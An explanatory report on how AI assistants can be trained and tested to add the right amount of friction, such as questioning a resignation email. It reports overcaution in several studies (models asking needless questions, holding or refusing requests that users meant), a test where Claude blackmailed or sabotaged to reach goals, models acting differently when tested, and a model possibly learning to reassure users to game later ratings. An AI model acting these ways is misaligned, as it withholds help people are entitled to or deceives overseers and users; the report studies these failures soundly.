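The same approach could teach an assistant when to question a resignation email. Suppose employees rate an assistant 4.5 for sending the email immediately and 4.0 for asking a question first, but anyone who later regrets the email changes their rating to 1. If 30% would regret sending it and the question prevents 60% of those mistakes, the average rating is 3.45 for sending immediately and 3.64 for asking first. If only 10% would regret it, the averages are 4.15 and 3.88. With these invented figures, hindsight ratings favour asking only when the chance of regret is above about 22%, so they can reward useful friction and discourage needless friction.

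A simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can only guess whether an employee will be glad to have resigned. If the simulator usually predicts that people who resign end up broke, the assistant will learn to discourage resignations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

The scoring would also need to change. Buying nothing scored 0, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more about what they had missed. Customers of the conventional chatbot averaged −0.16, so a chatbot that talked everyone out of buying anything would have scored higher. To train friction fairly, the simulation has to include what the employee loses by staying, such as another year under a bullying manager.

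Developers could use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, but these are hard to attribute to a single reply. Whether an employee regrets resigning six months later depends on the job market, their savings and their next manager, as well as on the one question the assistant asked. The trial proposed earlier would need about 900 people in each group to detect the effect of a question, so one person's outcome is almost no evidence of whether asking it was a good idea. A model trained on later ratings might also learn to reassure the employee, in the months before the rating, that they did the right thing.

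### Rewarding the whole conversation

A less ambitious change is to reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each possible reply by simulating the next few turns with a language model in the role of the user. The reward for a conversation is roughly

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement,

where length is the amount of text, λ sets how heavily to penalise it, and another AI model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is the average over the simulated continuations.

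In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes the code immediately and adds an unrequested step that removes common words such as "the". The trained model first asks what the user wants. An evaluator that sees only the first reply prefers the ordinary model's because it looks complete, but the evaluator prefers the trained model's question when it also sees the next two turns.

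Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and spent 10.4% less time. So when the user has left something unclear, a question can save more time than it takes, even within a single conversation. This kind of training would help an assistant learn to ask who should receive the resignation.

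It would help less with the question of whether to resign at all, because the benefit of asking it comes after the conversation has ended. The simulated users also had a fixed goal, and the researchers could compare the final result with a reference answer during training, but no such answer exists for the person who cut off their sister. The reward for engagement could also backfire in personal conversations, since Kleinberg and colleagues showed that people may keep going because they can't stop.

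### Training a model to prompt second thoughts

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to create friction when people working together hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task, which they call a frictive state. The model tries to get people to look at the evidence again without telling them the answer. With the programmer, it might say, "You're assuming this list is never empty. What does Tuesday's crash log show?"

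Their method uses two policies, meaning rules that a model learns for what to write. Given the dialogue *x*, the first writes a description φ of the disagreement, and the second writes an intervention *f*. The objective is

min over π_φ, max over π_f of E[P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) − β*D*(π_f) + β*D*(π_φ)].

P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) is the chance that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the disagreement alone. The first policy is trained to find the disagreements that are hardest to deal with, and the second is trained to write interventions that experts would want. *D* measures how far each policy has moved from the starting model, and the *D* terms keep both from moving too far.

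Nath and colleagues show that a single model can learn both roles from pairs of better and worse interventions, by minimising

E[(1 − β(Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))²].

Δ*R* measures how much training has shifted the model towards the better intervention when its input includes the description of the disagreement, and Δ*R*′ measures the same shift without the description. The loss is smallest when the two add up to 1/β, so the model learns to favour the better intervention by a fixed margin rather than by as much as possible.

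Natural examples of friction are scarce. In recordings of 500 groups solving a card puzzle, each group averaged only 3.5 remarks that prompted others to think again. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write and score interventions, which gave them 68,618 pairs for the puzzle and 56,698 for simulated conversations about weighing blocks. GPT-4o also judged the results by comparing each trained model with one that had only learned to imitate good interventions.

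| How often GPT-4o preferred the trained model | Standard preference training (DPO) | Frictional training |
|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| Block weighing, real dialogues | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Block weighing, simulated dialogues | 82.9% | 91.5% |

The advantage over standard training is clear on the simulated dialogues but within the margin of error on the real block-weighing dialogues. No live groups used the models, so it is unclear whether the interventions would have helped anyone solve a puzzle.

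The bigger problem for a policy on friction is that the test asked for an intervention every time, so it measured how well the models challenged people but not whether they held back when they should. A model could learn to sound like a thoughtful colleague without learning to recognise when the programmer has already read the crash log. Nath and colleagues call when to intervene an open problem and warn that too much friction could halt a task. They suggest allowing an intervention only once every set number of turns, or only when a separate check finds the task at risk. A written policy could include either limit as a fixed rule.

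### Teaching the reasons

A model that has seen only examples of friction may copy their surface features, such as asking a question whenever an email contains insults. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that explaining the reasons can work much better. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests where doing so would help it reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

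The researchers got the same improvement from a very different and much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude advised them. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so almost all the benefit depended on the quality of the final replies.

A developer could write examples of friction in the same way. The assistant in the example might ask what the employee hopes to achieve and add, "I'm checking once because you can't take this back. If you still want it sent, I'll send it." A model that learns this reason might check before it permanently deletes someone's photographs, even if none of its examples involved photographs. It might also learn to send the programmer's reversible fix without asking.

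It is unclear whether this would work for friction. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't blackmail people, but thoughtful people disagree about how hard it should press a saver. A model that learns to justify every question at length will also add friction, because its reasons take time to read.

### Will the training carry over?

A policy on friction has to cover jobs, code, families and money, and no set of training examples can include every situation. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like those in their test improved the test results without improving behaviour on separate audits. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant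 that has learned to question angry resignations might still help the saver buy the shares without mentioning that the auditor has quit.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents could check their progress against existing benchmarks. Developers have such benchmarks for flattery, but the balance between misses and false alarms is much harder to score.

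### When the correction goes too far

Training can also produce too much friction. The clearest measurements come from Wu and colleagues, who trained their model to collaborate on code and then tested it on questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, and its success on the clear questions fell from 90% to 72%.

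The trade looks worse when ambiguous questions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 26 of them instead of 8, but it would fail to answer 263 clear questions directly instead of 91. Telling the original model to ask more questions didn't avoid the problem either. One user of that version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

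Training is likely to overshoot whenever a developer penalises only one kind of error. The main measure used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues counts agreement with claims that deserve a challenge, but not challenges to claims that deserve agreement. That suits a study of sycophancy, but if it were the only training target, an assistant that challenged every claim would get a perfect score.

The mix of training examples can cause the same problem. In the earlier detector example, people would regret 5% of all requests and 30% of those it flagged. But if half of the training examples are requests that people regret, a model trained on them will estimate an 89% chance of regret for a flagged request. Under the decision rule's illustrative figures, an assistant choosing between a remark and an overnight hold should make the remark at 30% and hold the email at 89%. The developer's mix of examples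 would therefore lead the assistant to hold emails when it should only make a remark.

Developers can still train on matched pairs of cases, which teach a model what distinguishes requests that call for friction from those that don't, as long as they weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in real use. The examples should also continue past the assistant's first objection. If every example ends with the assistant's question, the model never learns what to do when the user acknowledges the concern and tells it to go ahead.

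## How a policy on friction could be checked

After training, a developer needs to check whether the assistant questions the right requests and leaves the others alone. Many existing tests can't show this because they count only missed challenges or only needless ones.

### Why a test must count both errors

As with training, a sycophancy test that counts only the times an assistant should have objected and didn't gives a perfect score to one that objects to everything. A test for preachiness has the opposite flaw. It counts how often the assistant lectures in response to reasonable requests, so an assistant that always complied would pass.

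An experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a one-sided test can mislead. The researchers adjusted a model's internal signals to make it less agreeable. With neutrally worded prompts, the model's sycophancy rate was only 5% before the adjustment, but the adjustment cut its agreement with correct factual statements by 30%. A test made up only of false statements would have missed this. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly finds that when models have no room to finish reasoning, making them less likely to give in to users also makes them less likely to correct their own mistakes. It recommends reporting both rates.

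Suppose two models each handle 2,000 requests, of which users would regret 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| False alarms | 95 of 1,900 | 475 of 1,900 |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 44% | 14% |

A sycophancy test would give both models the same score, although B bothers five times as many people who meant what they said. How much this difference matters depends on the level of friction. Under the earlier figures, a regretted resignation is 100 times as bad as a needless question, and asking a question prevents half of such resignations. A's questions are then worth 75 × 0.5 × 100 − 95 = 3,655, and B's are worth 3,275. Both models therefore do much better than one that always complies.

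If the models refuse instead, they prevent 80% of the regretted resignations they challenge, but each false alarm does twenty times as much harm. A's refusals have a net value of 4,100 and B's have a net value of −3,500, so B does more harm than a model that never resists. A test should therefore record whether the assistant resisted and how strongly.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs are useful for testing as well as training. A developer could write two copies of a resignation email, adding "I've been drinking since noon" to one and "I start my new job in June" to the other. The score is the difference in how often the assistant adds friction between the two versions. If it questions 70% of the emails that show signs of impairment and 10% of those that don't, it scores 60 points. An assistant that always objects or never objects scores zero.

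Other pairs should change something that ought to make no difference, such as the manager's name. Here the ideal score is zero.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used 48 such pairs to test when AI agents check with the user before acting. In one pair, a user asks the agent to tidy a downloads folder, and the agent proposes moving a file to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other. Three computer science students judged what the agent should do in each case.

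Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words, to test whether it could score well without judgement. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' decisions moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34. A policy can therefore agree with human labels often and still miss the differences that should change its decision.

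It is hard to write pairs of test cases that differ only in stakes or reversibility. Of the 24 pairs meant to do this, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Results also depend on the test's wording, since equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

Every model asked the user less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action, which is the most worrying result for a policy on friction. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a developer can't assume that an assistant that says it would pause before sending an email will do so.

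The three models that Pochampally tested with written rules did much better than without them. They scored between 97% and 100%, and all their mistakes were unnecessary questions. This supports writing the main limits on friction as fixed rules. Developers can also test such rules easily, for example by checking whether the assistant sends the email once the employee confirms.

### Comparing friction with later regret

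Matched pairs show whether an assistant reacts to the right signs, but not whether people with those signs regret their requests. A developer can check for regret with a calibration plot, which compares predictions with outcomes. The horizontal axis shows how much friction the assistant chose, and the vertical axis shows the share of users who later wished they had not gone ahead.

As in the study of regret proposed earlier, the assistant would comply with volunteers' requests unless someone was in danger, but record the level of friction it would otherwise have chosen. The results might look like these invented ones:

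| Level the assistant would have chosen | Requests | Later regretted |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Comply with a remark | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| Hold until morning | 50 | 20 (40%) |

Regret rises with the level of friction the assistant chooses, so it can tell risky requests from safe ones, but it chooses holds too readily. Under the decision rule's illustrative figures, a remark is better than simply complying when the chance of regret is above 5%, and a hold is better than a remark only when that chance is above 76%. The assistant is therefore right to make remarks where the regret rate is 20%, but it should also make them where it would have held the email, since the regret rate there is only 40%. That 40% is based on just 50 requests and is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but even the top of that range is well below 76%.

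### HumanAgencyBench and newer models

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested how well 20 models support people's ability to shape their own lives. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of simulated user messages and kept 500 for each of six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores.

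| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for missing information | 12.8% |
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correcting misinformation | 30.7% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% |
| Encouraging learning | 30.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. In those tests, the user cared more about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, than about money, and the model had to help without steering them back towards money. Anthropic's models averaged 23.3% and Meta's 56.2%. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%. A developer's models can therefore be good at avoiding one kind of interference and bad at another.

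Parts of the test are one-sided. Every message in the first category leaves out something important, so a model that always asked a relevant question would do well. In the decision category, users explicitly ask the model to choose for them, such as whether to quit a job, and the model loses points if it does. Some of those users might still want a straight answer after thinking it over.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted 40 of this test's criteria and applied them to ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. These figures don't measure how much models have improved, because the researchers marked each conversation as a pass or a fail and used simulated users who kept trying to make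 the model behave badly.

In one conversation that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues examined, a user was choosing between a stable job and a distant one with better prospects. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the two, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." The researchers count this as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. Terra did sound too certain, as it later admitted, but the user had repeatedly asked for a clear recommendation.

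### When less flattery means less warmth

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of overcorrection. A simulated user put pressure on eight models over five messages, in 500 situations. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from how the model treated the person, which included acknowledging what they shared, describing it accurately and respecting their choices. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to prioritise accuracy and, on four of the models, with an instruction to be both accurate and warm.

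| Share of conversations that failed | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, treatment of the person | 5.5% | 41.8% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, treatment of the person | 0.9% | 15.5% | Under 2% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy instruction and miss the rise in cold or dismissive replies. The third instruction avoids most of that trade-off, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

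Coldness and false alarms are different errors, because an assistant can warmly pester someone who made up their mind months ago. The rule about respecting users' choices comes closest to measuring this kind of false alarm, but models broke it in at most three conversations per run, so the test provides little evidence about how often models resist a settled decision. It does show that sycophancy and coldness need separate scores.

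### Replies to people in distress

In *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), the independent researcher Eunna Lee studied requests that come with signs of distress. In each conversation, the user first said they had felt like they were dying that day, then that people treated them as past their prime at thirty. They then asked for one of three things that might make others respect them: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss with drugs and perhaps surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on three models and recorded whether the reply said that what the user wanted wouldn't solve the problem, and whether it helped the user pursue it as a solution.

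| | Said it wouldn't solve the problem | Helped the user pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Nearly every reply contained some challenge, so a test that only looked for pushback would rate the three models about the same. Lee criticises GPT and Grok for giving users the means to do something the models had just said wouldn't help. Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly and then uses that as a reason to help.

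A follower of Mill would approve of much of this, because the model gave its opinion and left the choice to an adult. Claude's record looks worse by that standard. When people asked about a bag, it gave no shopping advice and instead averaged four questions per reply. Lee also thinks this approach sacrifices the user's autonomy, and proposes adding one brief cue to an otherwise helpful reply, such as a different way of seeing the problem. Lee hasn't yet tested whether this works.

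Lee didn't run the matched request, for a designer bag without the distress, so the results can't show whether Claude was responding to the user's state or would have resisted the purchase anyway. Each set of 100 runs also repeated one script, so it covers only one situation. The models are already out of date. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models under ordinary instructions, and Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that helped most readily in Lee's study, was the least sycophantic and the most likely to treat people coldly. The two studies' tests differ too much to prove that Grok changed, but a developer should rerun them for every new model.

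### Measuring real conversations

Simulated users can't show how often these problems arise in practice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An AI classifier found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, praised people only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

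Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality, and by these figures account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, as it might with the user who cut off their sister. It was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

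Anthropic used these findings in training. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in the same ways, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against Claude's constitution. To test the new models, it gave them real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things changed between the models.

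The study measures only how often Claude fails to challenge users when it should, so the sycophancy rate would not show whether Opus 4.7 had also begun to question people who had good reasons for leaving a partner. Anthropic says it has started to monitor whether Claude preserves users' autonomy, and suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

Follow-up surveys could measure both errors, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users regret a request. If 40% of those 50 answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, the researchers get 20 regretful replies out of 210 and estimate that 9.5% of users regret a request, when the true figure is 5%. They can reduce this bias by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

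Reviewers also need to look at conversations the assistant did not flag, since any cases it missed will be there. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, in which clinicians reviewed a random 600 without seeing the automated results. If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample that size, missed cases probably make up less than 3 in 600, or 0.5%, of all conversations. But if only 1% of conversations involve a crisis, the chatbot could still be missing up to half of those.

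Developers could also repeat the randomised trial proposed earlier after each update, using a small group of users. Without random assignment, trends are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of distorted judgement became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people were sending feedback.

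### Who gets challenged and who gets affirmed

Average error rates can hide unequal treatment, as with the night workers in the earlier example. To check for this, a developer can send the assistant the same request from users who differ only in age, gender, religion or dialect, and compare how often it challenges each one. The check should also cover approval, since an assistant might tell men they were right to leave a partner and ask women whether they had considered counselling.

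Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran a partial audit by giving each scenario a teenage and an adult version. The models did better with teenagers on average, but they were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone to teenagers than to adults. The simulated users' messages varied with their age and the model's replies, so age may not explain the whole difference.

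Lee suspects that gender affected the results of the study of distressed users. Designer bags are associated with women, and some models may have been more protective because they inferred that the user was a woman. Grok suggested a Rolex, possibly because it inferred that the user was a man. Comparing responses to two requests that differ only in the user's stated gender would test this.

Treating users equally doesn't always mean giving them identical replies. Kempermann and colleagues found that the safety of advice depends on the user's circumstances. A saver with heavy debts, for example, may need a warning that a wealthy one doesn't. It is fairer to compare how often the assistant needlessly questions people in each group who later stand by their decisions. If that rate is 30% in one group and 10% in another, the assistant's mistakes burden the first group more.

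### Biased judges and other limits

AI judges may share the faults they are supposed to detect. HumanAgencyBench's main judge, o3, was also one of the models tested. In the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna judged ten models, including itself, and came second to Terra, a model from the same family. Pulipaka and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as one they tested, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. A judge that is biased towards a certain kind of reply will probably miss the same fault in related models, though these overlaps don't prove favouritism.

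Agreement between AI judges is only weak reassurance. In HumanAgencyBench, agreement among four AI judges ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, o3's agreement with their average was 0.58. People agreed even less with one another, at 0.32, so human ratings aren't a firm standard either. Developers should report how much people disagree, especially about requests like the one about the sister.

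Later regret is a better standard, but the assistant can influence it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot not to reveal which way it was steering people. If an assistant spends weeks talking about family loyalty, those conversations may lead the user to regret cutting off their sister. The assistant would then appear to have predicted a regret it caused. Researchers should ask about people's values beforehand, have someone other than the assistant conduct the follow-up, and include a comparison group that didn't discuss the decision with the assistant.

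Following up also reduces users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, because linking them would have revealed too much about individuals. A study of regret has to connect a request with what the same person says months later, and the most useful cases involve jobs, money and families. Such a study should therefore use volunteers, keep only the answers it needs and let people withdraw. Volunteers may be more reflective than other users, so the results could underestimate how often people regret what they ask for.

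Finally, models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in tests. Tests that continue real conversations are harder to detect than invented ones, but the best check is to compare test results with real use. If an assistant asks the user before 40% of irreversible actions in a test but only 5% of similar actions in real use, the developer should rely on the 5% figure.
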